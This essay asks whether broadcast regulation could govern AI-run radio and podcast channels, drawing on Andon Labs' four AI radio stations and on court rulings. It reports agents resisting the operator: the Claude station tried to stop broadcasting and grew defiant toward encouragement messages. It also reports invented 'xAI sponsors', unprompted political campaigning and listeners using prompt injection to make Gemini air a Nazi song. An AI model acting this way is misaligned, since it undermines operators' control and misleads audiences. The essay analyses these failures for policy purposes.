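# Broadcast regulation as a template for governing AI-run media channels

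## What are AI channels, and what does broadcast regulation consist of?

An AI channel is a continuing public outlet whose words an AI system chooses without a person approving each item. It may be a radio stream, a video stream, a podcast feed or a social media account. Broadcast regulation is a much older body of law, under which governments decide who may run a radio or television station and what the station owes the public in return. Lawmakers could assume that a person at the station had chosen the words. That assumption no longer holds when software writes and speaks a whole programme, and the question is how much of the law still works without it.

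### Three degrees of autonomy

Stations that use AI vary widely in how much work they leave to people. At the lowest degree of autonomy, a synthetic voice reads a script that a person wrote. For example, a local newsroom might write its midnight bulletin at eight in the evening and use a clone of the newsreader's voice to read it on air. Such an outlet falls outside the definition of an AI channel, because a person chose every word.

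At the middle degree, an AI presenter writes its words as well as speaking them, and an editorial team sets the limits. Couleur 3, a music and comedy station of the Swiss public broadcaster, tried this for thirteen hours on 27 April 2023. In the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*, the station's head, Antoine Multone, described three months of preparation, in which the staff cloned the real hosts' voices and taught the system how long they usually talk. The audience learned of the experiment only at noon, six hours in. The staff feared the clones would put fake news on air, so people read every text before it went out.

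That last check keeps Couleur 3 just outside the definition. Without it, the same set-up would have been an AI channel, and stations face commercial pressure to do without it. Futuri, a company in Cleveland, Ohio, sells stations an AI host that draws its material from a scan of social networks and 250,000 news sources and can feed directly into a station's automation system. Its chief executive, Daniel Anstandig, told the Reuters Institute in *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?* that fewer than 30% of North American radio stations have more than four hours of live local programming with a human host. A station that buys an AI host to fill the remaining hours has little reason to pay someone to read each line first. AI presenters have also moved beyond one-day trials, for example at Absolut Radio AI, a German station with a broadcast licence.

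At the highest degree of automation, an agent (an AI system that acts through other software as well as producing text) chooses the music, writes the spoken segments, buys what it needs and publishes the result by itself. The clearest example is Andon FM, for which the company Andon Labs gave each of four AI models an internet station and $20, as it described in *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026).

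The degrees describe how people have arranged the work, and the same model can be used at any of them. A station can move from one degree to the next by removing a single step from its workflow, and its listeners may not hear a difference.

### Who regulates broadcasting

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses individual radio and television stations. The President appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Both the First Amendment and the Communications Act, the statute that created the FCC, bar it from censoring what stations air.

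In Britain, anyone who wants to broadcast on television or radio needs a licence from the regulator, Ofcom, according to its *Licence information*. Ofcom also takes complaints about on-demand programmes, telephone companies, postal services and websites.

In Germany, the states are responsible for broadcasting. Their media authorities (*Landesmedienanstalten*) license and supervise private broadcasters under a treaty among all the states, the *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2020). Public broadcasters answer to their own supervisory bodies.

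### The parts of broadcast regulation

American broadcast regulation, as the FCC describes it in its public guide *The Public and Broadcasting*, has eight parts, and a legislature could adopt some of them without the others. Proposals to regulate a new medium "like broadcasting" tend to treat these parts as a single thing.

Broadcast regulation begins with permission to transmit. An applicant must show that it is qualified to run the station and that its signal will not cause objectionable interference to others. It then receives a construction permit, usually with three years to build, followed by a licence for up to eight years. In exchange for using public airwaves, the licensee must serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity". The classic justification for this exchange is the scarcity rationale, the argument that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one.

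The United States places few conditions on broadcast content. Stations may never air obscene material, and may not air indecent or profane material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC also acts against certain hoaxes and against deliberate distortion of the news, but otherwise leaves content to the licensee. It does not review anyone's qualifications to gather, edit or announce the news, which leaves room for an AI presenter. British law sets more conditions, including due impartiality, which requires licensed broadcasters to treat matters of political controversy impartially.

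Separate rules cover elections. In the United States, a station that lets a legally qualified candidate appear for four seconds or more must offer equal opportunities to the other candidates for that office, unless the appearance was part of an exempt news programme. Candidates for federal office can also insist on buying a reasonable amount of time on commercial stations. In Germany, a party with at least one approved state list in a federal election can claim appropriate airtime from private broadcasters and pays no more than the broadcasters' own costs.

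Identification rules require a station to tell its audience who is broadcasting and who has paid for material. At the natural break closest to the start of each hour, the station must announce its call letters and the community it serves. If anyone has given or promised money or anything else of value to get material on air, the station must disclose this at the time of the broadcast and name the sponsor. The FCC bases the sponsorship rule on the principle that people should know who is trying to persuade them. Neither rule requires the station to say who wrote the script or whether AI wrote it.

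Record-keeping supports the other parts of broadcast regulation. Most stations keep a public inspection file on an FCC website. It holds the licence, ownership reports, requests for political advertising time and a quarterly list of the programmes that the station believes dealt most significantly with local issues. The file is not a transcript, and the FCC itself keeps no records of specific programmes, so evidence of the exact words broadcast depends on whether somebody recorded them.

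Complaints therefore matter a good deal, and they depend on someone having listened closely enough to object. The FCC asks listeners to contact the station first. If they then complain to the FCC, it asks for the call letters, the date and time, and the name of the programme, with a recording or transcript if they have one. The FCC can act only if the complaint alleges a breach of the statute or of its own rules and policies.

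At renewal, the regulator reviews the whole licence term. Before it extends a licence, the FCC must find that the licensee served the public interest, committed no serious violations and committed no lesser violations that together show a pattern of abuse. The application form includes questions about whether a court has made findings against the owners for a felony or for fraudulent statements to government, and about what interests foreigners hold. Members of the public can file a petition to deny the renewal, and stations must announce the deadline on air.

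Sanctions make the other parts of broadcast regulation enforceable. The FCC, for example, can respond to breaches of its employment rules with reporting conditions, fines, a shortened licence renewal or the loss of the licence. The German treaty likewise provides for orders against offending broadcasters, fines and licence revocation.

### Licensed stations and internet streams

Most of these duties depend on holding a licence, which an internet stream does not need in the United States. An archived FCC page, *Radio Information from Outside the Audio Division*, states, "No authorization is needed to start a 'radio' station on the Internet." The FCC's manual is less absolute, stating that in general the agency does not regulate information provided over the internet. So if an AI presenter speaks the same sentence on an FM station and on a web stream, the FM licensee must keep a public file,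 make an hourly announcement and renew its licence. The stream's operator has none of these duties, although general law such as defamation and copyright still applies.

Legislators choose where to draw the line between broadcasting and the internet, and they have extended broadcast duties online before. Television programmes that aired with captions must keep the captions when a distributor puts the programmes online, even though the website needs no licence.

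Britain makes the same distinction for radio. Ofcom's *Radio broadcast licences* recommends an internet station as the simpler way to start a service, since it needs only the music licences that anyone using recorded songs must buy. In August 2026 a Lincolnshire district council that had received complaints about noise from a station's live broadcasts asked Ofcom whether the station had a licence. Ofcom replied in *Freedom of Information request* that the station had no licence and did not need one because it broadcast only online.

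Germany's interstate media treaty, the *Medienstaatsvertrag*, defines broadcasting by the form of the service. Broadcasting is a linear service of sound or moving pictures, delivered by any means of telecommunication, that is journalistically and editorially shaped. The public receives it simultaneously, on a schedule that the listener cannot change. A round-the-clock internet stream can therefore count as broadcasting and may need a licence, though the treaty exempts some programmes. A podcast, which each listener starts at will, is in a different category and needs neither licence nor registration. A stream on which an AI agent picks each item only when the last one has ended fits the definition of broadcasting awkwardly, because the listener cannot alter the order but it is doubtful whether anyone has fixed a schedule.

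People seem to encounter AI content least on licensed radio. Coats (2026) reported in *Study* that, in a survey by the research company Sounds Profitable, 10% of people who had listened to AM or FM radio in the past month said they had come across fully AI-generated content there, the lowest figure for any of 17 media. The figure is uncertain because listeners can report only what they recognised, and a single synthetic clip counts as much as a whole channel. Still, it gives some reason to think that a rule confined to licensed stations would miss most of the AI content people encounter.

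### A speaker with no staff

There is a case for looking to media law even though governments have already begun to write laws for AI. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2024) argues that generative AI continues the line of search engines and social networks. On this view, statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, which sort systems by the measurable harm they might do, are poorly suited to a medium, where what matters is whether the public can trust it. Abiri's proposed remedies come from the debate over social networks and include changes to liability shields and more competition between platforms. One worry in that debate is that personalisation draws each user into a narrower conversation. An AI channel gives everyone who tunes in the same words, so it is closer to a broadcasting station than to a chatbot.

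Legislators and regulators wrote the broadcast rules for stations with a responsible human staff, but the proposal is to apply them to AI channels, which have none. This difference would hardly affect some of the rules. For example, any scheduling program can announce a station's name once an hour.

Other rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. A false report of a crime or catastrophe breaks the FCC's hoax rule only if the licensee knew it was false and it directly caused substantial, foreseeable public harm. If an AI agent invents an explosion while nobody at the company is listening, the report may cause harm without the licensee knowing it was false. The FCC's policy on news distortion has a similar gap. The FCC investigates when people with direct personal knowledge supply evidence of intentional falsification, and it is most concerned about orders from management to employees.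 Such evidence would exist if an operator had instructed the model in writing to slant the news, but not if the model did so unprompted.

Which country's law applies to a broadcaster can depend on where its staff work. Under the *Medienstaatsvertrag*, a television broadcaster with its head office in Germany falls under German jurisdiction if it also makes its editorial decisions there. If it makes them elsewhere, jurisdiction can depend on where a substantial part of the programme staff works. A channel that an agent runs from a rented server has no programme staff, so this second test cannot be applied to it.

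### Operator and model supplier

If the speaker cannot be held responsible for what it says, a company must be, and an AI channel usually involves more than one company. The operator is the person or company that sets up and runs the channel. The model supplier is the company that trained the underlying AI model.

With RadioGPT, an early Futuri product, the operator and the model supplier were different companies. According to *Radio Stations Test AI DJs*, Futuri's software identified trending topics in a station's area, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the script, and another model voiced it. The local station that aired the result was the operator, OpenAI was the model supplier, and Futuri was a vendor in between. Suppose the script accused a local shopkeeper of a theft that never happened. The station chose the product and could switch it off, but it did not write the script. OpenAI shaped how the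 model writes but probably did not know of the station.

Anstandig told the Reuters Institute that Futuri takes measures to suppress spam and baseless content to keep false information off the air, but that "Broadcasters are always ultimately responsible for what they place on the air." Vendors have an obvious interest in saying so, but the FCC takes the same position on licensed stations and has long applied it to programming from human suppliers. A network such as NBC or Fox can fill much of a station's day, yet the FCC does not license networks unless they hold station licences themselves, and it holds the local licensee responsible. A company supplying an AI model would be in the same position as the network. The FCC requires stations to place in the public file any contract that lets an outside party provide their programming, and an agreement with an AI vendor that writes whole shows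 would plausibly belong there.

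## What do AI channels do when nobody supervises them?

The most detailed public record of unsupervised AI channels comes from the four Andon FM stations, which Andon Labs put on the air in December 2025. The company lets AI agents run real businesses by themselves, earlier ones being vending machines, a shop and a café, and reports what goes wrong. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson wrote in the Hacker News discussion *We let AIs run radio stations* that the stations were meant to test which model runs a radio station best, not to make the best possible AI radio. Andon therefore left faults on the air that a commercial operator would have had reason to fix.

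### How the stations worked

When Andon published its account in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was running a station called Thinking Frequencies, GPT-5.5 OpenAIR, Gemini 3.1 Pro Backlink Broadcast, and Grok 4.3 Grok and Roll Radio. At least three of the four stations had run on earlier models through the winter.

Andon gave all four agents the same prompt: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." It also told them that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever. The part of the prompt that Andon published contains nothing about accuracy, balance or taste.

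Each agent started with $20, which bought a few songs, and then had to earn money to buy more. It chose the music, scheduled programmes and kept the queue full around the clock. It could search the web for news, read and answer posts on X, take calls from listeners, and check its accounts and audience figures. For the first months, the software connecting each model to these tools ran a simple loop in which the model picked a song, queued it, wrote some commentary, checked X and started again.

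### Repetition on the Gemini and Grok stations

Andon thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best of the four presenters in its first week. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden while avoiding a meeting. After 96 hours it was running short of material and began to describe historical disasters, following each with a pop song. It gave the wind speed, storm surge and estimated 500,000 deaths of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, then played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha, which includes the line "It's going down". The model's reasoning text from before it spoke confirms that it chose the song for that line. A rule against false statements would not cover a segment like this, because the problem is poor taste.

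On 17 December Andon replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and the commentary filled with phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "sound hierarchy". The sign-off "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. The station was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, about once every six minutes. The agent also divided the day into eight named shows, including "The Operational Manifest" at 5 a.m., and wrote them all to one template. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, about 99% of the station's commentary followed this pattern for 84 days in a row. A likely cause is that a language model bases each new line on the text before it, so a phrase that has appeared often becomes more likely to appear again.

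Grok's first problem was mixing its private reasoning with its script. It broadcast fragments of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Later the station gave the same weather report, 56 degrees with clear skies, about every three minutes for 84 days, or some 40,000 times. The report was presumably wrong for much of that period.

Grok 4.3 took over in May and nearly stopped talking. Only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any speech. When it did speak, Andon found that it sounded more human than before. But around the time of the public launch, listeners on Hacker News reported that the station kept repeating one sentence introducing "All Blues" by Miles Davis, in a slightly different voice each time. One of them found it still doing so five hours later. Another, citing the station's statistics page, reported that it had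 played "Sandstorm" by Darude 228 times in 14 days. Petersson replied that Andon knew the station was broken.

### GPT's uneventful station

The GPT station had none of these problems. It spoke in slow, literary prose and named producers and release years when introducing records. Its type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) was 35%, well above that of the other three stations.

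It also avoided politics. The Decoder reported that the station mentioned real political entities an average of 1.3 times a day and never more than 11 times, while each of the other stations exceeded 100 mentions on several days. Andon presented it as the example of AI radio when nothing goes wrong. That description is fair for a music station, but a station with duties to inform the public would need to do more. The fairness doctrine, for example, required broadcasters to cover public controversies.

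### Claude's campaign

The Claude station came closest to the conduct that broadcast regulators have historically worried about. In January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The station, then running on Claude Haiku 4.5, found the story and kept covering it. It named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. In one link between songs, it described tear gas in the streets of Minneapolis and protesters demanding accountability, then introduced Katy Perry's "Roar".

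The agent also took up labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, then objected to its own round-the-clock work and tried to end the broadcast. Andon set up automatic messages of encouragement to keep the station going, but the agent treated them as orders from an authority and grew more defiant. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to real immigrants' rights organisations.

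Those organisations had not asked for the publicity, and nobody at Andon had decided to give it to them. The company thinks the choice of story was "probably arbitrary" and that a different week's news would have produced the same fervour about another cause. If so, an operator cannot predict which disputes its station will take up, or which side it will take, from its own intentions or the model's reputation.

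In April, Andon moved the station to Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder described the station as apparently more stable since then, but the change was only partial. In May, a listener in the Hacker News discussion reported that the station was playing a lot of union protest music, with commentary, and was easy to steer towards politics.

### Real and invented sponsors

The agents were poor at business. In the first six months, only Gemini sold any advertising, charging a startup $45 for a month of on-air promotion. Several other negotiations failed. Barrett Media (2026) put the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars. Petersson said on Hacker News that most of the income so far had come from donations.

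Grok's broadcasts included boasts about "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist. Sponsorship rules are aimed at the opposite problem, where a station takes money and conceals it. An invented sponsor still misleads the audience about who supports the station, and it could mislead a real advertiser who wants to know which other brands are associated with it. It could also embarrass the company named, in this case xAI, which supplies the model.

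### Results since the public launch

Andon FM had almost no audience in its first months. Its audience grew after Andon opened the stations to the public on 14 May 2026. By then, Andon had also moved all four agents to the more capable software that runs its shop and café, which let them send emails and manage longer tasks as well as choose the next song.

Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's assistance, summarised the results that Andon published on 7 July, including the four stations' totals since the launch.

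| Station | Model family | Listening hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR | GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

These hours amount to an average total audience of 20 to 30 people at any moment across four stations. Revenue had risen to about $5,700, and the agents spent most of it on more songs. They could now write software, buy advertising and approach companies by email, but they mostly kept to their old routine of buying music, talking and reacting to listeners.

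The best-behaved station of the winter came third. Andon attributed Claude's lead partly to warmth, since Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and GPT seldom did. Four stations are too few to establish what attracts an audience, but an operator who depends on listeners and donations has no commercial reason, based on these figures, to prefer the model that caused the least trouble.

Some of the new listeners set out to manipulate the presenters. One paid the Grok station a dollar, and the agent treated this person as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others persuaded Gemini to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. This is a familiar weakness in computer security called prompt injection, in which a model that takes in messages from outsiders may follow instructions hidden in them. A prankster who calls a conventional phone-in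 can embarrass the presenter but does not gain control of the playlist, whereas on Andon FM the presenter answering the caller also chose the records and handled the money.

Andon eventually paused the Grok station because its output had deteriorated so badly. If this was a sanction, the operator imposed it. No regulator was involved, and the station had no licence to revoke because it was an internet stream.

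### How far the results can be trusted

Each model ran one station once, and two readers in the Hacker News discussion saw the problem with this. One wondered whether two separate Claudes would develop similar personalities, and the other argued that each station could have arrived at its themes by chance. Later research supports them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed thirteen separate agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on the same simulated island with the same starting files. Each ran for thirty hours. The software cleared the agent's session every hour but kept its notes, memories and programs. The thirteen agents took up diverse activities. Running a radio station is a very different task, but in both settings an agent works for a long time from a record of its own earlier choices, so a small early difference can grow, and a second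 Claude station might have developed different themes.

The four stations are therefore not reliable evidence of how the four companies' models behave in general. The headline of O'Brien's report in The Verge, *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*, goes further than four runs can support. The runs do show that each of these failures can happen under an ordinary commercial instruction, without anyone asking for it, but they can't show a regulator how often it will happen.

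The model changes make it harder to tell what caused the stations' behavior. Gemini's jargon gradually appeared after the switch to Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that the new model caused it. But the station had already begun to run short of material under the old model, and the catchphrase appeared almost three weeks after the switch. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are also the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and more capable models might have done better. That is only partly reassuring, since an operator who wants a station without staff is probably trying to save money on the model too.

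Andon blamed the simple loop for part of the weak business results, and the loop may well have encouraged repetition. A former radio employee recalled in the Hacker News discussion that by 2005 commercial stations used scheduling software that limited how often an artist could appear in a day. Such a limit would have dealt with the 228 plays of "Sandstorm" without a better model. It would not have changed the politics, and the better software that Andon installed did not prevent the marching song or the dollar sponsor.

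Almost nobody was listening in the winter, so the agents had little feedback that might have broken their repetitive habits, but the campaign about Minneapolis also probably influenced very few people. Larger audiences would bring more correction and more attempts at manipulation, and the summer's results include some of both. For example, a listener who sent a donation and asked for more variety got a Bill Evans record.

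### Other channels without an editor

Andon FM is an experiment, and its operator watched it but seldom stepped in. Inception Point AI is a business with eight employees that publishes about 3,000 podcast episodes a week with AI presenters, according to an article quoted in the Hacker News discussion. Nobody checks or edits the episodes, which the company's representative defended by saying that the topics are low-stakes.

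The same passage gives about 750,000 downloads a month. Even if every download were of a new episode, that would be an average of fewer than 60 per new episode. An error in one episode would reach very few people, and quite possibly none of them would know enough to object. A regulator that waits for complaints would learn little about such a company, although its total audience is far larger than Andon FM's.

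An older case is *Nothing, Forever*, an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that began running around the clock on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022, with OpenAI's language models writing the dialogue. Twitch quickly suspended it for 14 days in February 2023 after its lead character delivered transphobic lines in a stand-up routine. Its makers, Mismatch Media, said that their usual model had stopped working and that they had switched to a less capable one. They had also wrongly believed that OpenAI's content moderation was in place. The models of that period were far weaker than those on Andon FM, but the case shows that what looks like a technical repair can change a programme's content.

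A change of instructions can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how Grok began using that name on X after an update in July 2025.

AI channels no longer need a company to run them. Pilgrim Dot Farm, a round-the-clock internet station that appears to be one person's project, uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One model writes the news and the presenter's talk, and another writes the commercials. Listeners can submit a line of text, which the system turns into a song. Twitch could suspend *Nothing, Forever*, and OpenAI could have cut off its access to the models. The developer of a downloaded model can't cut off access, so any control has to come from the operator, the web host or whatever law applies to them.

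### The failures a regulator would have to deal with

These channels suggest six kinds of failure, which call for different remedies:

- One-sided advocacy: the channel campaigns for one side of a public dispute, although nobody at the operator chose the cause.
- Calls to action: the channel sends its audience to real organisations, or urges people to do something, without the knowledge of the operator or the organisations.
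- False business claims: the channel announces sponsors that do not exist, or presents a trivial payment as a major sponsorship.
- Silence: the stream stays available but carries almost no speech, or repeats one sentence for hours.
- Drift after a change of model or instructions: the operator alters the software, and the content changes in ways that nobody intended or checked.
- Manipulation by outsiders: a listener gets the channel to broadcast something that the operator would have refused.

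## Why was broadcasting regulated more than print, and do the reasons reach AI?

Democracies that license broadcasters and require them to be impartial rarely impose either requirement on newspapers. A government that wanted to use broadcast law to address the failures of AI channels would therefore need a reason to treat them like radio stations rather than newspapers. Courts have accepted three main reasons for regulating broadcasting more strictly: frequencies are scarce, broadcasts enter the home uninvited, and broadcasting has unusual power over public opinion. American courts have relied on scarcity and intrusion, while European courts have put more weight on influence.

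### Scarcity of frequencies

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest statement of the scarcity rationale in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). On 27 November 1964, WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station, carried a programme in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred J. Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, the defeated Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist links. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ruled that the fairness doctrine required WGCB to send Cook a tape, transcript or summary of the attack and to give him time to answer, whether or not he would pay for it.

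While the station was fighting this ruling in court, the FCC turned its practice into written rules. A station that aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial public issue had a week to notify that person and offer a chance to reply on air. An association of broadcast news directors challenged the rules and won in a lower court. The Supreme Court decided the two cases together, ruling for the FCC in both without dissent.

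The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so somebody has to decide who may transmit. If 100 people want licences and there are ten frequencies, the government must turn away ninety people who have the same claim as the ten it admits. The ten therefore have no constitutional right to keep their frequencies to themselves. The government could have made several speakers share each frequency by the day or the week, so it may take the milder step of giving the whole frequency to one licensee and requiring that licensee to let others answer. The Court saw the licensee as a proxy for the community and put the public's right to hear a range of views above the licensee's right to choose them.

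The broadcasters objected that stations would avoid controversy if airing it could oblige them to give away time. The Court called this speculative, but said it would reconsider if the rules reduced coverage. The broadcasters also argued that technology had ended the shortage of channels. The Court replied that in August 1968 broadcasters had taken or applied for 84 of the 85 commercial channels in the ten largest television markets. It added that established stations owed part of their advantage to the government's original decision to choose them, so a few vacant channels elsewhere would not be enough to invalidate the rules.

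### Why newspapers did not have to print replies

Five years later, newspapers won on similar facts in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). The *Miami Herald* had published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida House of Representatives, and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply of up to the same length, in the same type and in as conspicuous a place.

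Tornillo's supporters argued that economics had made newspapers scarce, even though the government had not rationed printing presses. Chains owned much of the press, starting a competing paper had become almost impossible, and, according to one report they cited, newspapers competed effectively in only 4% of large cities. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this argument at length and did not dispute the facts, but it unanimously struck down the law. It held that an order to print something restricts an editor in the same way as an order not to print it. Printing a reply takes space and money, and editors would avoid that penalty by avoiding controversy. Even a reply that cost nothing would intrude on the editor's job of deciding what goes into the paper.

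The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The Court expected newspapers to censor themselves, though it had thought the same concern speculative for radio, and its opinion in the newspaper case does not mention *Red Lion*. The best explanation is that the shortage of outlets had a different cause in each case. The government had chosen who could use each radio frequency and legally barred everyone else, but it had not stopped anyone from starting a newspaper in Miami, however expensive that would have been.

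An AI stream on the internet, like a newspaper, does not need a broadcast frequency. Andon Labs launched its four stations without one and did not displace another speaker. A licensed FM station that uses an AI presenter still occupies a frequency that others cannot use. In American law, the scarcity rationale can therefore support duties on that station, but not the same duties when the presenter appears only online.

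### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that scarcity did not justify special rules even for radio. He pointed out that nearly every resource is scarce, including land and labour, and that governments do not usually give these to the applicants they consider most deserving. Moss and Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003) quotes his comparison with a piece of land. If one person tried to grow wheat on it while another used it as a car park, the result would be as chaotic as two stations on one frequency. The law prevents this by giving someone the exclusive right to use the land. Coase proposed that the government define similar rights to frequencies and sell them. On this view, there were 100 applicants for ten frequencies because the frequencies were free, and at a high enough price only ten applicants would remain.

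Regulators and the industry ridiculed the proposal, but the FCC eventually adopted auctions. The first took place on 25 July 1994, and by the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 wireless licences for $52.6 billion (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*). The auctions show that a government can prevent interference without judging what each applicant intends to say, but the early sales were for paging and mobile telephone services, so they don't show how a market would affect the variety of opinion on the radio.

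Moss and Fein think Coase misunderstood what Congress feared. They found that lawmakers in the debates of the 1920s worried less about using frequencies efficiently than about a single company gaining control of what one of them called "the most potent political instrument of the future". Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could start new ones, but if it bought most of the powerful radio stations, the public would be helpless. An auction would not prevent this, because the trust might be the highest bidder.

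Thomas Hazlett has a less flattering explanation, which Moss and Fein also discuss. He argues that politicians wanted influence over the new medium, established broadcasters wanted protection from competitors, and licensing served both. The two explanations are compatible, since a politician can fear a monopoly and also want to decide who gets a licence.

Moss and Fein argue that Congress regulated radio because stations were both scarce and politically powerful, and that it would have left the matter to the market if either condition had been absent. AI channels are not scarce, because anyone who dislikes one can start another, even without a company, as Pilgrim Dot Farm shows. So even if AI channels became very influential, the reasoning of the 1920s would not justify licensing them.

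The scarcity rationale is now disputed in broadcasting too. The advocacy group TechFreedom (2026) told the FCC in June, in a dispute over equal time for candidates, that the Supreme Court had not relied on *Red Lion* since 1984. It contrasted Joe Rogan's podcast, which has 14.5 million followers and no equal-time duty, with *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, which had the duty and averaged 2.69 million viewers an episode. Followers and viewers are different measures, as TechFreedom acknowledges, but the figures make it hard to describe broadcasting as the one medium on which public debate depends. TechFreedom expects the Court to overturn *Red Lion* eventually, but for now the decision still binds lower courts.

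### Intrusion into the home

In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court gave a reason other than scarcity for requiring American stations to keep indecent material off the air during the day. One afternoon in October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI played a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeated the words he said nobody could use on the public airwaves. A man who had heard it while driving with his young son complained. The FCC declared in an order that it could have penalised the station, but it imposed no penalty. The Court upheld the order by five votes to four.

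The majority reasoned that a broadcast reaches people at home, where their right to be left alone outweighs a speaker's right to intrude. Listeners who tune in late miss a warning given at the start, and switching off doesn't help once they have heard the words. Broadcasting is also unusually accessible to children, including those too young to read. The Court concluded that the FCC could restrict indecent language at times when children were likely to be listening, even though adults had a right to hear the same monologue elsewhere.

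In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to the internet. Congress had made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, or to display patently offensive material where minors could see it. The Court struck these provisions down. It observed that the internet, unlike broadcasting, had no history of such regulation and had room for a practically unlimited number of speakers. It also accepted the lower court's finding that users seldom came across such material by accident, because reaching it took several deliberate steps.

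Someone who opens an AI station's website takes deliberate steps of that kind. The finding fits less well when software picks the next item. If a smart speaker or social media feed moves on to an AI channel the listener never requested, the listener is in much the same position as the father in the car. But the Court has not revived the intrusion argument for such services. When it let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it relied instead on the state's power to keep sexual material from minors.

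Extending *Pacifica* to AI channels would in any case achieve little, because its argument covers indecent language and none of the most serious failures on Andon FM involved any. The Claude station's political campaign would have been lawful on any American station at any hour.

### Influence on opinion

In its first broadcasting judgment, in 1961, the German Federal Constitutional Court also started from scarcity, citing the shortage of frequencies and the high cost of running a station. But in 1981 it held that the legislature would have to regulate private broadcasting even if those conditions ended.

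The court starts from Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects the freedom of broadcasting. It treats this freedom as serving the public, because its purpose is to let individuals and society form opinions freely. The court also argues that broadcasting has special reach, immediacy and suggestive force, because it can bring the same event to millions of people as it happens, with voices and pictures that make it more compelling than print. If one social group or the state controlled such a medium, the court reasons, citizens could not form their opinions freely. The legislature must therefore organise broadcasting to reflect the range of opinion in society, and cannot simply leave this to the market.

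None of these premises involves frequencies, so the argument can apply to a medium that doesn't use them. In a 2018 judgment on the public broadcasting fee, the court said that the internet had made the task more important. It was concerned that platforms use algorithms to select material that holds people's attention, and that users find it increasingly hard to separate fact from opinion.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted a related argument in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). The organisation wanted to show a television advertisement with a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements refused it, because British law bans political advertising on television and radio and treats campaign groups as political. The organisation said this violated its freedom of expression under Article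 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that without it, wealthy groups could buy an unfair advantage in the most influential medium, and noted that the organisation could still campaign in print, online and in broadcast discussions. The majority also defended limiting the ban to broadcasting, even though the internet was by then widely used. It reasoned that people choose what they look at online, so online information does not reach them at the same time or with the same impact as a broadcast.

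That answer compares broadcasting with browsing. A continuous AI radio stream is more like FM radio, since everyone listening hears the same words at the same moment and can only stay or leave. An agent that searches the web for news can also comment on an event within minutes. But current AI channels lack reach, and a court concerned with influence would have no reason to worry about audiences as small as Andon FM's. The argument would be stronger if an AI channel attracted an audience like that of a national station, but it would then depend on audience size and apply equally to a human presenter with the same following.

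### How far AI can change political opinions

The German court's third property, suggestive force, is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to measure it for AI. The largest experiments appeared in 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

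The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the models moved opinions by an average of about 16 points, mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and nearly 30% of the most persuasive version's factual claims were inaccurate.

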